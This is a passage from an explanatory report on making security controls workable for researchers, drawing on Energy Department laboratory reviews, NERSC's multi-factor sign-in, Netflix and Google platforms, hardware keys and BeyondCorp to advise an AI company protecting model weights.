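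Some of these lapses look like workarounds. Investigators found that one person under suspicion had received a high clearance only because someone wanted to avoid the delay of processing a visit. Background checks could take years, and in the 1980s the backlog exceeded 120,000. With delays that long, clearing people in case they need it later saves everyone trouble. Quicker checks might have removed much of the temptation to do so. A researcher might likewise request broader access to model weights than today's task requires, to avoid having to ask again later.

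The panel's evidence about scientists' attitudes was weaker. Many officials blamed the laboratories' scientific culture, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board admitted that these officials had no agreed definition of it. The panel suggested that nuclear physicists might resent rules from administrators who didn't fully understand their work. That is plausible, but much of the resistance the panel documented came from managers and officials. For example, Energy Department staff disputed and delayed a presidential order on counterintelligence. Officials had also learned that they could defeat reforms by waiting for the energy secretary to leave, since the department had had nine secretaries in 22 years.

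Confusion also explains some of the record. Sandia, one of the laboratories, had answered to nine security organisations within the department. Staff who receive contradictory instructions can't follow all of them, however much they care about security.

The panel said the evidence of espionage was not conclusive. It also complained that some critics had presented ordinary delay and bureaucratic confusion as conspiracy. The Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* reprints these findings.

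### What the Hamre commission found after the crackdown

The department tightened security after two scandals at Los Alamos. In one, a physicist was suspected of passing nuclear information to China but was never convicted of espionage. In the other, two hard drives with classified weapons data disappeared in 2000 and turned up more than a month later in an area investigators had already searched twice. A 19-member commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, then examined science and security at the department's laboratories and reported in 2002.

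In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre describes many of the new measures as misguided or misapplied. The department had imposed them everywhere, including on laboratories that did no classified work. Morale fell, most of all at the weapons laboratories, and scientists and security staff stopped trusting each other. Security staff thought scientists would protect secrets only if detailed rules forced them to, while scientists thought security staff cared more about proving that people had followed the rules than about protecting secrets.

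The Commission on Science and Security found no scientist who thought protecting national security information was unimportant. This seems to contradict the Rudman panel, but few scientists would tell an official commission that such protection didn't matter. The two sides disagreed about what needed protection and how much.

The commission also criticised the department for spending on security without considering the *opportunity cost* to science, meaning the research that people could have done with the same time and money. Its summary does not quantify the lost research. A company could estimate this loss by recording how many experiments each team completes before and after a new control.

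Hamre's main advice was to protect a few highly sensitive "islands" well instead of spreading the effort over the whole "ocean" of ordinary research. For an AI company, the islands would be the late checkpoints of its best models. If researchers need the same approvals to use a small model that anyone can download, they will reasonably conclude that the rules have little to do with risk.

Both reports may be right, because they describe different periods. The laboratories neglected security for years, and the department's hurried response then burdened people who had few secrets to protect. The Rudman panel and the commission both blamed muddled lines of authority and wanted security to become part of everyday work. The panel admired the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, because its security officials helped plan each project and had the same vote as other managers.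 The commission wanted scientists to have a similar voice in security policy, and a company could adopt both ideas.

The evidence that this works is thin. Hamre wrote that he was "convinced" scientists will protect secrets if the rules are clear and scientists help make them, but the commission didn't test this. According to AIP, the Energy Department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the 45 recommendations, but that doesn't show how many it finished. Lab Manager's *Strained Relations Between NNSA and National Security Laboratories Threatens Quality of Science* reports that a later National Academies study concluded the laboratories' security had improved enough to need no special attention. Even with better security, staff still felt that headquarters was micromanaging them.

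### How NERSC made room for automated work

Anyone who stole a login to a supercomputing centre could use it as easily as its owner. In May 2020 several European centres, including the one that ran Britain's ARCHER supercomputer, cut off their users' access after intruders got in with stolen credentials. Scientists often have accounts at more than one centre, so an intruder who breaks into one may be able to get into another.

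*Multi-factor sign-in* makes a stolen password less useful by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app. NERSC's codes change every 30 seconds, so a script can't store one for later. A script that connects every half hour would need 48 codes a day, including about 16 while its owner was asleep. NERSC (2018) acknowledged that entering a code every time didn't suit automated work.

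Many scientists had avoided typing passwords by using an *SSH key*, a file that proves the user's identity to a remote computer. Those keys never expired. NERSC replaced them with a service called sshproxy, which works in three steps:

1. The researcher runs a small program on her own computer and enters her password and a code.
2. The service sends her a new key that expires after 24 hours.
3. Her scripts use the key to reach any NERSC system that she is allowed to use.

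A key stolen at a random point in its 24-hour life works for another 12 hours on average, whereas a permanent key works until somebody notices the theft. The service protects less well against an intruder who stays on the researcher's laptop, because the intruder can copy each new key as it arrives.

A key that expires after a day is too short-lived for some work. One user complained in a 2020 survey that jobs could wait more than a week to start. A script on that user's own computer that collects the results would need a key that lasts longer. NERSC (2019) offered named users longer-lasting keys, for example ones valid for a week. Permission to request these keys typically expired after a year, so a forgotten script would not keep its access indefinitely.

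NERSC introduced multi-factor sign-in in stages. At first users could turn it on and off, as NERSC (2018) explained in a September briefing. They could use a desktop program or a hardware key instead of a phone. In January 2019 NERSC made it compulsory for most users and held help sessions during the change, according to its *User Actions Required for Allocation Year 2019*. It also stopped allowing permanent SSH keys, according to its *Using sshproxy*.

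### What users thought of it

Once sign-in is compulsory, people have to enrol whether or not they accept it, so complaints are more informative than enrolment numbers. NERSC's *2018 User Survey Results* draws on 577 responses, collected between December 2018 and February 2019 as the requirement took effect. It lists the requirement among the main sources of dissatisfaction, along with queues and storage limits. Some users were more positive. One called the new sign-in a nuisance, but "not so much of a pain that it hurts my work", and another said sshproxy made it much less painful.

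A year later, NERSC's *2019 User Survey Results*, based on 824 responses, reports that dissatisfaction with the requirement had greatly decreased. Users now often named easy sign-in as one of the centre's strengths. This suggests that much of the early friction came from setting up and learning the new system.

There are other possible explanations. NERSC gave no counts of these comments, only about one in ten active users replied each time, and anyone who had given up on the centre would not have received the second survey. Overall satisfaction is a poor measure of a single control, because long queues bothered users more than sign-in did. It fell from 6.38 to 6.22 out of 7 in the first survey and, after NERSC adjusted for a new rating scale, was still 6.22 in the second.

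Eddie Baron, an astrophysicist who models stars, told NERSC (2018) that he needed sshproxy only once a day and that it didn't interrupt his work. He had worried about leaving his phone at home, but NERSC let users print five backup codes. NERSC published his story to prepare others for the change, so he may not be typical. His worry is still useful to designers, because backup codes are very easy to provide and remove a good reason to share a colleague's account.

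*What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*, a 2019 paper by the NERSC staff who introduced multi-factor sign-in there, describes the more difficult challenges as largely social. Berkeley Lab may have expected social difficulties too. According to its *What is Multi-Factor Authentication?*, operations staff had to use multi-factor sign-in for email and other business applications from May 2018, while scientists could choose to from that September. An AI company can't exempt its scientists in this way, because they are the people who open the weights.

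### Other ways to keep scripts running

Other centres have tried different arrangements. The University of Alberta's *Automation in the context of multifactor authentication* describes separate entry computers for automated work, which don't require a second factor but allow far fewer actions. Researchers have to request access and explain which commands and tools they will use. The University of Sheffield's *Tips for working with MFA* shows users how to open new connections through an existing one, so they sign in less often.

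| Arrangement | How the work continues | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| NERSC's standard key | Scripts use one key for 24 hours | Log in as the researcher until it expires |
| NERSC's longer key | Named users get a key that may last a week | The same, for several more days |
| University of Alberta's automation computer | Scripts connect without a code, but only for limited tasks | Carry out those tasks |
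| University of Sheffield's shared connection | New sessions reuse an open one, which lasts ten minutes after use | Use the open connection from the researcher's own computer |

For model weights, the Alberta arrangement looks safest. A nightly evaluation needs only to load one checkpoint and record the scores, so the company can limit the script's permissions to that. A stolen 24-hour key with all of the researcher's access would expose many more checkpoints. But limited permissions suit only work that people can describe in advance, which they often can't do for exploratory research.

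### Waiting inside a secure data environment

Scientists who study confidential records, such as health data, often have to work in a *secure research-data environment*. They connect to it remotely, use the software installed there and can't take the records away. Staff usually check tables and charts before releasing them, in case they reveal something about an individual. The fictional researcher's output-limited environment is similar, except that her reviewers look for weights.

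The number of checks can matter more than how long each one takes. Suppose a check takes two working days and a researcher revises a chart four times after comments from colleagues outside the environment. Including the first version, she waits ten working days for a chart that took an hour to make. She may respond by exporting everything she might need in one large batch, which is harder to check. If her colleagues could view drafts inside the environment, she would avoid most of the wait.

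Missing software causes a separate delay. A researcher can't start an analysis until the packages it needs are available, and each package may depend on several others that also need review. A company should therefore measure separately how long people wait to get access, to get software and to get results out.

### Introducing a control to researchers

**A pilot should use real workloads.** The company should include its longest job, its most frequent one and one that runs over a weekend, because a volunteer who signs in once at midday will not discover that a script fails at three in the morning. The pilot also needs enough jobs to catch uncommon failures. If a control breaks one job in 50, a pilot of 20 jobs has about a 33% chance of revealing the problem, compared with about 87% for a pilot of 100.

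Other centres have also introduced controls in stages. *Securing HPC*, a 2017 conference paper, describes a phased introduction of multi-factor sign-in on supercomputers with more than 10,000 accounts. Economou and Oshrin (2022) recommend starting with test users. They then extend the requirement to new users, who can sign in without a second factor for the first 30 days. A month without full protection is too long for the most valuable weights, but the company could allow it for small or public models while people learn the system.

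**Existing automation has to work on the first day.** Before introducing a new control, the company should list every script that accesses weights, find its owner and test it under the control. Some scripts will belong to people who have left. The company should find these during the pilot, because if it switches them off by accident, a team may rebuild them somewhere less visible.

**A respected scientist should help decide when the control is ready.** The best choice is someone who runs many jobs and whom colleagues ask for help, because a famous researcher who no longer writes code won't notice most of the problems. The company should let this person delay the launch if an essential job fails. In return, they should work under the finished control. If the best-known researcher gets a private exemption, everyone else will conclude that the rule applies only to people with less influence.

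**People need to know how long they will wait.** NERSC publishes waiting times for its job queues, and one user praised this in particular. Another found the averages only somewhat helpful because they didn't predict when a particular job would start. Average approval times would have the same problem. If 90 of 100 requests take 20 minutes and the other ten take two days, the average is about five hours, though no request takes close to that long. It would be more useful to publish that nine in ten requests take 20 minutes and explain which kinds take two days, so that researchers can ask early or choose a different experiment that afternoon.

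## Building an approved route that is quicker than the alternatives

Researchers who know how long an approval takes can plan for the wait, but some will still use a side server if it gets them a result sooner. A company can discourage this by building a *paved road*, a supported platform with security built in, which teams choose because it is the easiest way to work. The platform provides deployment (putting a program into use), credentials, logging and access control together, so a team doesn't have to arrange each separately.

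### Netflix's optional platform

Encrypted connections depend on certificates, digital files that prove a server's identity. Certificates are awkward to request and set up, and a service can stop working when one expires. After the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, Netflix built Lemur, a tool that makes certificates easy to request, then renews and monitors them automatically. Jason Chan, the company's head of security, used Lemur to explain the paved road in a podcast interview, The Secure Developer's *Ep. #28, Developer Empathy with Jason Chan of Netflix*. He said developers could still handle certificates themselves, but they would have to choose a supplier and make sure that nothing expired.

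Chan wanted "guardrails instead of gates", so that developers could keep working within safe limits without stopping to ask the security team. He left the tools optional because Netflix lets staff make their own decisions and holds them responsible for the results. He also described informal peer pressure to use the central services, so staff were not entirely free to choose.

The later results were mostly about speed. *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale* (Thomas, 2022), a talk by a Netflix engineer, says that a team could go from an empty project to a working internet application with secure sign-in in under ten minutes, usually without a manual security review. *The Show Must Go On* (Hasnain, 2021) quotes a Netflix post saying that this saved days or even weeks per application. Developers liked getting their applications to users sooner, and didn't necessarily care that the platform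 began as a security project.

An AI company could attract researchers in the same way, by putting its fastest chips and best analysis software in the approved environment. But making that environment optional is a poor way to protect valuable weights. A Netflix developer who lets a certificate expire mainly breaks their own service, while a researcher who copies weights to an unapproved server puts the whole company at risk and couldn't make up for the loss if the weights were stolen. Thomas also warns that an optional platform may not work well if the security team is still held responsible for failures by people who don't use it.

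The company could make the platform compulsory for its best models and optional for small or public ones. If researchers avoid it when they have a choice, it is probably too slow or lacks something they need.

### Secure defaults at Google

A platform can still leave developers with security decisions to make. Google's *safe coding* removes some of them. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), a Google technical report, uses databases as an example. A program looks something up by sending the database a line of text called a query. In an attack called *SQL injection*, a visitor types a database command where the program expects something like a name. If the program adds that text to the query, the database may carry out the command.

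The usual defence was to teach developers to be careful. Google instead changed the function that sends queries so that it accepts only a special type of text, which developers normally build from words in the program itself. The program sends the visitor's words separately, and the database treats them only as data. If a developer puts the visitor's words into the query by mistake, the program won't compile, so it never runs. This works even if the developer doesn't know about the danger.

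Some code does need the risky function. Google's tools block the function by default and show an error message that should point to the safe alternative. A developer who still needs the function must ask a team of experts to review the code and add it to a list of exceptions. Kern acknowledges that this process adds friction on purpose, and says it is sustainable only if developers almost never need an exception.

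The table shows the reported effect on three types of flaw. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers through a website they trust. Memory errors let a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. The earlier figure for cross-site scripting comes from Kern's 2024 article *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, and the others come from his 2025 report.

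| Type of flaw | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Tens a year in each large web application | Less than one report a year across hundreds of applications |
| SQL injection | No figure given | No reports in more than a decade across hundreds of applications |
| Memory errors in Android | 76% of all vulnerabilities in 2019 | 24% in 2024 |

Reports include only the flaws that somebody found, and Google exempted some older code from the checks for cross-site scripting. The Android figures are shares, so they could fall because other flaws became more common. That is unlikely to explain the whole change, because other flaws would have had to increase about tenfold if the number of memory errors had stayed the same.

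The Android team achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer programming languages, while most of the existing code stayed in the old ones. An AI company could likewise run new experiments through the approved route first and convert its old scripts later.

For model weights, the risky function loads the whole file and returns it to the researcher. The fictional interpretability researcher could instead call a function that compares two named checkpoints and returns a chart. She wouldn't have to decide where to keep a copy, because she would never have one. Safe coding protects against honest mistakes, but Kern says it is not meant to stop malicious developers. A thief might use many permitted requests to extract the weights piece by piece, so the company would still need output limits.

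### Replacing direct access with audited tools

Google has also changed how engineers work on its production systems, the ones that serve its users. They used to connect to a machine and type commands directly. Most of them now go through a *safe proxy*, a program that receives the command and decides whether to run it. A book chapter by Google describes what happens when an engineer wants to stop a running job:

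1. The engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name in front.
2. The proxy records the request and checks that the engineer may make it.
3. Because the command is risky, the proxy waits for a second person to approve it.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the result.

Commands that can do little harm, such as listing how much computing power a service is using, can run without approval. If engineers needed a colleague's permission to check a usage figure, they would soon want the old connection back.

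*Zero Touch Prod*, a conference talk by Google engineers (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), explains why an approved route is needed. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one such outage is about 1.4% in a team of 14 and about 75% across 100 teams of that size. Asking each person to be a little more careful would barely change the 75% figure.

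They estimated that the new rules could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they considered. They examined a sample of the reports that engineers write after outages, then applied the result to the rest. The estimate therefore depends on judgements about what would have happened under the new rules. Because it covers outages rather than thefts, it doesn't show how much safer the proxies made Google's data.

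In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) describe how their team ranked the ways to change a production system, from full automation down to emergency access, and required people to use the highest-ranked one that would work. After enforcement began, the number of commands that engineers ran by hand with a colleague's approval fell by half from the previous year. Nobody on the team kept standing access that they could use alone. This is one team's experience, and Beekley and Bird don't say whether the team had as many changes to make in both years.

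They also say that getting a colleague's approval takes about a minute, whereas the fictional researcher waited forty minutes. Both companies require a second person's approval, but her company has given its staff a much stronger reason to avoid asking for it.

### The order of work

A company that wants to replace a workaround should leave closing it until last:

1. **Find the commonest tasks.** Suppose logs and interviews show that researchers carry out 500 tasks a week that involve weights. They compare checkpoints 200 times, run evaluations 150 times and restart failed runs 75 times. The other 75 tasks are of many different kinds.
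2. **Build for those tasks first.** Three tools would cover 85% of the work in this example. Researchers should try early versions, because a tool can be secure and still miss the point. Thomas mentions a secure storage service at Netflix that failed because it didn't solve the problem developers actually had.
3. **Time the whole task by both routes.** The clock should start when a researcher decides to do the task and stop when she has a usable result.
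4. **Move each team's existing work across.** Security engineers should convert the scripts themselves where they can. Google, in a 2024 overview of its secure-design work, says it uses automated tools to switch old code from risky functions to safer ones.
5. **Close the old route.** The company should do this once teams have completed their normal work on the new one, and keep an audited way in for emergencies.

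The third step needs to include time lost to failures. If the approved tool takes 20 minutes when it works, but one run in five fails and each failure adds an hour, it takes 32 minutes on average. Researchers will notice that this is slower than a side server that takes 25. Fixing the failures would help more than making the successful runs a few minutes faster.

Closing the old route before its replacement is ready leaves researchers with no approved way to do the work that depended on it. Suppose a company shuts down a side server six weeks early, and 40 researchers each need to compare checkpoints three times a week. They will need to make 720 comparisons in those six weeks. If they make a new unapproved copy for only 5% of them, the company will have 36 copies in places it doesn't know about. Some researchers will also have found a method they like, and the replacement will have to compete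 with it.

Google removed direct connections in a similar order. According to *How Google protects its production services* (last updated June 2024), the company first built a central system to monitor and control the connections, then removed them for most staff. Teams with predictable routines got tools that did only those jobs, and teams that couldn't predict their commands got proxies that checked each one. A few teams that debug the most difficult problems kept direct access, with a second person's approval. Google's account shows that this order can work, but doesn't compare it with removing the connections first.

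Sometimes an old route is too dangerous to leave open while engineers build a new one. If late checkpoints are on a poorly protected server, the company can't wait six weeks for a replacement tool. It could close the server and assign two engineers to run comparisons for researchers inside the protected environment until the tool is ready. This would be slow and expensive, but researchers would still have an approved way to get results.

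Leaving both routes open indefinitely is also a mistake. Researchers under pressure will return to whichever they know best, and the company will have to pay for and protect both. Google configured its servers to refuse direct connections outside emergencies. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest counting how often staff use emergency procedures when there is no emergency, which is a good way to find tasks that the new route doesn't yet support.

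### Uncommon tasks and the cost of upkeep

Paved roads work best when many teams do similar things. GitHub runs hundreds of services, and its own platform typically handles web applications, data-processing jobs and monitoring systems. Research includes more tasks that nobody has done before. Thomas lists "paved roads next to steep cliffs" as one type of failure, in which a platform quickly alienates teams whose work has to be different.

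A tool for a rare task isn't always worth building. Beekley and Bird's team changes a few unusual credentials by hand, with a colleague's approval, because automation would save only a couple of hours a year. Suppose a tool takes 200 hours to build and 20 hours a year to maintain, and saves half an hour each time someone uses it. If researchers use it 2,000 times a year, it saves more time than it has taken to build and maintain after about 11 weeks. If they use it ten times a year, it saves only five hours, which is less than the time spent maintaining it. A company might still build it if the alternative would expose a whole model.

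According to a copy of a Netflix post, the company's central teams build for common needs and leave developers to meet the rest themselves. An AI company can't do this with weights, because a team that builds its own way to open them has effectively built another side server. A better model is Netflix's treatment of *power users*, developers who need broad permissions for work that its tools don't support. In a talk published by InfoQ, Netflix engineers compare separate cloud accounts for such teams to a firebreak. An AI company could similarly give exploratory researchers a separate output-limited environment that holds only the checkpoints they need.

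Permissions cause a similar problem. McPeak, a Netflix engineer, notes that developers in a hurry tend to write very broad permissions, while a central team that reviews every permission is likely to slow them down. Netflix therefore gives each new application a standard set of permissions and automatically removes the ones it doesn't use. Chan said that Netflix rarely had to reverse a removal, but a researcher might lose a permission they need only once a quarter. Starting with broad access is also riskier for weights, since a thief needs to read a file only once.

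The platform needs constant upkeep because any change to the researchers' software can break it. The chapter on proxies lists running costs and the risk that one failure will block everyone as drawbacks. According to another Google chapter, removing direct access takes extensive automation, new interfaces and reliable approval systems. Kern reports that a small team maintains Google's safe-coding tools for thousands of developers. An AI company would have to spread the cost of such a team over far fewer people.

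The cost may still be reasonable. Five full-time engineers work a total of 40 hours a day. In the earlier estimate, security controls took up 62 minutes a day for each of 200 people. If the platform saved each of them 12 minutes a day, that would add up to 40 hours, enough to offset the engineers' time even if it didn't reduce theft.

### How far to trust the builders' figures

Nearly all of these results come from Netflix and Google, describing platforms they built. Both have reason to present their work well, although Thomas was unusually open about failures. Neither company reports a comparison with similar teams that kept the old tools, and other defences may have improved during the decade when cross-site scripting declined at Google. Google also controls its own programming tools and keeps much of its code in one place, which makes a default easier to enforce there than in a laboratory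 where researchers install new software every week.

Outside research partly supports the argument. Employees in Kirlappos's thesis said they had less need to share passwords when access was quick. But some staff at the Dutch professional services firm used unapproved tools because the approved ones lacked a function, so a quick platform won't be enough if it can't do what staff need.

In more recent experiments by Alhindi and Hallett in 2025 and Yan in 2026, the security rules that participants wrote themselves gave unreliable protection, which supports taking security decisions away from users. But none of these studies compared staff who had a quick approved route with staff who didn't, so they can't show how many workarounds such a route would prevent.

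An AI company could make that comparison when it introduces its own platform. If it has 12 research teams, it could give the platform to six chosen at random and leave the old route open to all 12 for a month. It would count how many unapproved copies each group made per 100 tasks. With so few teams, the test would detect only a large difference, but a platform that is quicker than the side server should produce one. If the six teams keep making copies, the company should find out what the platform lacks before it closes any existing route.

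## Choosing sign-in and device checks

Researchers on an approved platform still have to prove who they are, often many times a day, and their devices have to be checked too. These checks are mainly meant to stop outsiders with stolen passwords, but badly designed ones also stop honest staff.

### How a hardware key works

A *hardware security key* is a small device, usually with a USB plug, that proves its owner's identity to a website. Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, in *Security Keys*, describe the type that Google gave its employees to use along with a password. When an employee registers the device with a site, it creates two linked numbers. The site keeps one, the public key. The other, the private key, never leaves the device in a form that anyone else can read. Signing in then takes five steps:

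1. The site sends a random number, called a challenge, to the employee's browser.
2. The browser passes it to the device, with the address of the site it is really connected to.
3. The device checks that it has a private key for that address.
4. The employee touches the device.
5. The device uses the private key to sign the challenge, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

The second and third steps defeat phishing. Suppose an attacker copies the company's sign-in page at an address that differs by one letter, and an employee types her password there. If the company uses six-digit codes, the attacker can collect her code on the same page and enter it on the real site before it expires. If the company uses hardware keys, the browser gives the device the fake address. The device has no private key for that address, so the sign-in fails even if she doesn't notice the difference.

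The user must touch the sign-in device to approve a request. The touch shows that someone is present, so malicious software on her computer can't use the device silently. But the device has no screen to show what she is approving, so the software could still send its own request at a moment when she expects to touch the device.

### Google's switch from codes to keys

Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees. Lang and colleagues compared them with one-time codes, which at Google came mostly from another USB device. Employees signed in markedly faster with the keys. Most had a tiny key that stayed in the computer, so they didn't have to find it and plug it in. During the period studied, 3% of sign-ins with codes failed, but none with keys did.

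Codes also led to more support requests per employee than keys throughout the transition. Google's support staff estimated that switching to keys saved thousands of hours a year. For a company of that size, 5,000 hours would be about six minutes per employee, so the lower failure rate of keys may matter more to staff than the saving in support.

The researchers worked for Google and had helped design the keys. Their timings for employees came from a two-day period, so they may over-represent people who sign in often and are well practised. The researchers also say the security benefit is hard to measure because it consists of attacks that didn't succeed. Yubico, which makes hardware keys, later claimed that Google had no confirmed account takeovers after introducing the keys. That is encouraging, but Yubico benefits from the claim and doesn't say how many takeovers there were before.

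### Compulsory sign-in at universities

Universities have provided more independent evidence, mostly about Duo, a service that sends a prompt to the user's phone. Colnago, Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *It's not actually that horrible*, studied its introduction at Carnegie Mellon University. A notice in the computing department's news feed had little effect on enrolment, but an email from the provost, a senior university leader, led many staff to enrol, and about 75% had enrolled by the deadline. Only about half of students had enrolled three months later, probably because only students with university jobs were required to.

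Users generally found Duo annoying but easy to use, and people who hadn't tried it expected it to be harder than users said it was. Half of the respondents to the second survey said Duo had got in the way of a task at least once. In the month of the deadline, about 24% of all help-desk requests were about Duo.

The requirement also exposed account sharing. Some students had given their parents their passwords so the parents could pay tuition bills. Once Duo was required, the parents had to contact the student for a code, and one student complained of calls during class. The university already offered separate accounts for parents, but this student didn't seem to know. An AI company should expect similar complaints from teams that share logins and arrange proper access for each person before the requirement starts.

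In *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability* (2020), Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues analysed more than 37 million log entries from the University of Illinois and the University of California, Berkeley. They estimated that the second sign-in step took the average user about 23 minutes a year at Illinois and 16 at Berkeley. But more than one attempt in 20 failed or was abandoned. Most people recovered within a minute or two, but for about a fifth of users, the typical gap before the next successful sign-in was a day or more. Some of them may have given up on a task that could wait.

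Berkeley let users skip the second sign-in step for 30 days on a computer they had already used, and Illinois did not. This removed 70% of the second steps at Berkeley, yet its users spent only about a third less time on them than users at Illinois. One reason was that Berkeley's services logged people out after 15 to 30 minutes of inactivity, compared with 8 to 12 hours at Illinois. A company that lets researchers skip the second step on their laptops can lose much of the benefit if it logs them out too soon.

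Phone prompts may now be quicker. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026), a study at the University of California, Irvine, found that users of a shared computing cluster took 7.8 seconds on average to answer one, excluding the slowest 5%. But 4.35% of attempts failed after the user had entered the right password, mostly because nobody answered the prompt in time. Of 57 people surveyed, 25 had been unable to sign in at least once, usually because they didn't have their phone.

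Most of those 57 people used Duo once or twice a day. A researcher who answered 40 prompts a day would spend only about five minutes on them, but at the same failure rate she would have nearly two failures a day. Failures may also bother people more than the time does. Prapty and Tsudik found no relationship between how long people took and how annoying they found Duo. At Carnegie Mellon, people who had more problems, such as a flat battery or a phone in another room, had a lower opinion of Duo. This may be partly because annoyed people remember problems better, but a company could still do more good by preventing failures than by making each prompt a second faster.

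### Passkeys

A *passkey* uses the same kind of private key but can replace the password. The user unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN. Some passkeys stay on one device, such as a hardware key, while others synchronise between the user's devices through an online account.

*From TOTPs to Security Keys* (Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski, 2025) reports a five-week study of 34 employees at a German IT company. Employees who unlocked a hardware key with a fingerprint signed in nearly five seconds faster than with a password and code. Unlocking it with a PIN was not significantly faster, but employees were more satisfied with both methods than with the password and code. They complained mainly about inconsistency, because the remote connection and some other services still needed separate logins, a problem that better keys would not have fixed.

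AI researchers also have to sign in to remote servers. In an experiment in *SSH-Passkeys* (2025), people using passkeys for this finished a task in under six minutes on average, while those using ordinary SSH keys took more than 21. The result is weak evidence about daily use by experts, and unattended jobs would still need separate credentials like NERSC's.

*Why Aren't We Using Passkeys?* (Lassak, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with security managers and other specialists about why few companies had adopted passkeys. One of the biggest obstacles was letting people back in after they lost a device. Synchronised passkeys make this easier, but anyone who takes over the account that synchronises them may get the passkeys too. For access to weights, a passkey that stays on one hardware key is probably safer, with a second key registered as a spare.

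### Repeated prompts and lost keys

An attacker who has an employee's password can keep sending sign-in prompts to her phone until she approves one by mistake or to make them stop. If she had a 3% chance of approving each prompt, 30 prompts would give the attacker a 60% chance of getting in. *Challenges with Passwordless FIDO2 in an Enterprise Setting* (2023) cites breaches at Uber, Dropbox and Cisco as evidence that some second factors remain vulnerable to repeated prompts or to fake sites that relay a code. The paper does not specify which attack each company suffered.

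Users rarely have a reason to refuse a prompt. In the Irvine logs, they pressed "deny" only 42 times after nearly 44,000 correct passwords. Most prompts were presumably genuine, but this kind of routine leads users to approve prompts out of habit. Berkeley used a setting that prevented more than one prompt from going out at once, which stopped about 77,000 requests in a year. Many probably came from impatient users who had clicked twice. A hardware key gives stronger protection because an attacker at another computer can't send it a request.

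| Sign-in method | How an outsider may still get in | What often locks out honest staff |
|---|---|---|
| Code from a phone app | A fake page passes the code to the real site | The phone is missing or has no power |
| Phone prompt | The employee approves the attacker's request | The phone is missing or the prompt doesn't arrive |
| Hardware key | Malicious software uses a session she has opened | The key is lost or doesn't fit the computer |
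| Synchronised passkey | The attacker takes over the account that synchronises it | The employee loses access to that account |

An attacker can also avoid all four methods by persuading the help desk to reset the account. At Illinois, support staff sometimes checked a caller's identity by asking for the last four digits of a bank account, which a thief might have been able to read from a stolen payslip. Reynolds and colleagues describe one honest user who didn't know the digits and another who refused to give them.

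Google gave each employee an average of about two keys, one for each computer, which makes a complete lock-out less likely. An AI company could also make recovery stricter for more sensitive access. A researcher who loses all her keys could get her email back after a video call with her manager, but have to appear in person before she can open weights again. If restoring even her email took two days, she would have a strong reason to borrow a colleague's login.

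### One request through BeyondCorp

Many companies trust anyone on their internal network, so an intruder who gets in can reach a great deal. After a sophisticated attack in 2009, Google began to replace this arrangement with a system called BeyondCorp, according to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. BeyondCorp uses *context-aware access*, which grants or denies each request based on the user's identity, the device's condition and the sensitivity of what they want to open.

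Suppose the interpretability researcher is at home and opens a tool that compares checkpoints. Her browser connects to an *access proxy*, a server that stands between users and the company's internal tools. Google's employees connect through an access proxy whether they are at a desk or in a café, as Software Engineering Daily's *Google BeyondCorp* (2018) explains. She touches her hardware key to sign in, and her laptop presents a certificate that identifies the device.

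The proxy must then check the laptop's state. *BeyondCorp* (2016) describes an inventory that continuously collects information about known devices, and gateways that can require a minimum level of trust. The inventory shows that her laptop belongs to the company, has an encrypted disk and is up to date, so it has the highest trust level. The checkpoint tool requires that level, and her team is allowed to use the tool, so the proxy gives her access.

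At three o'clock she postpones an urgent update, which lowers her laptop's trust level. Her next request to the checkpoint tool fails, although she can still open the café menu. An ordinary internal network might have let her, or an intruder using her laptop, continue all day.

The device checks take none of the user's attention unless something is wrong. The user also doesn't have to start a VPN, the encrypted connection that remote staff often need to reach an internal network. Context-aware access is therefore a promising way to add security without using much of the compliance budget, though Google's accounts of its own system don't show whether it reduced workarounds.

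### Unexplained refusals and unlisted machines

If the researcher sees only "access denied", she can't tell whether the cause is her laptop, her permissions or a fault in the tool. She may ask a colleague to run the comparison for her when restarting her laptop would have solved the problem. Google's *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* describes a browser extension that shows employees the state of their connection. The paper also warns that detailed refusals could help attackers. As a compromise, the company could show the full reason only to people who have signed in with a hardware key on a known laptop, and give everyone else a reference number. It could also announce urgent updates a few hours before enforcing them, unless the flaw is too dangerous to leave unpatched that long.

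Device checks are harder to apply to research machines. Saltonstall (2018), in *Preparing for a BeyondCorp world*, advises companies to start with an authoritative list of the computers their employees use. A server that a research group built from spare parts may not be on any list, and an experiment may depend on an old driver that an automatic update would replace. If the company labels all such machines unsafe and cuts them off, researchers will probably move files to and from them through their laptops.

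The company could instead list these machines at a lower trust level, with a named owner. The machines could run small or public models but not open the most valuable checkpoints. If a group needs both the old driver and a valuable checkpoint, engineers could install that driver on a machine inside the protected environment.

### A permitted user who copies the weights

Lang and colleagues designed hardware keys to protect against malicious websites, stolen passwords, tampering with network traffic and malicious software, but not against the keys' owners. Context-aware access has a similar limit, because it controls whether someone can open a file but does little to restrict what she does with it afterwards.

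The fictional researcher who copied two checkpoints to her group's server would have passed all these checks. She was signing in as herself, her laptop could have met every security requirement, and she had permission to read the files. The proxy might have refused a direct request from an unlisted server, but she could have downloaded the checkpoints to her laptop and sent them on from there. Only the protected environment's limits on copying and export would prevent that.

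Better sign-in can still help after someone has copied the weights. A key that needs the owner's fingerprint is much harder to lend than a password, so the security team can be more confident about who made the copy and can ask that person what it was for.

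## Granting exceptions that end

The security team may find that someone copied a checkpoint because no approved tool could do the job. If the work can't wait for a new tool, the company may have to grant an *exception*, also called a waiver: formal permission not to follow a control. Companies usually intend exceptions to be temporary, but the person who holds one has little reason to give it up, and everyone else soon forgets that it exists.

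### Waivers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

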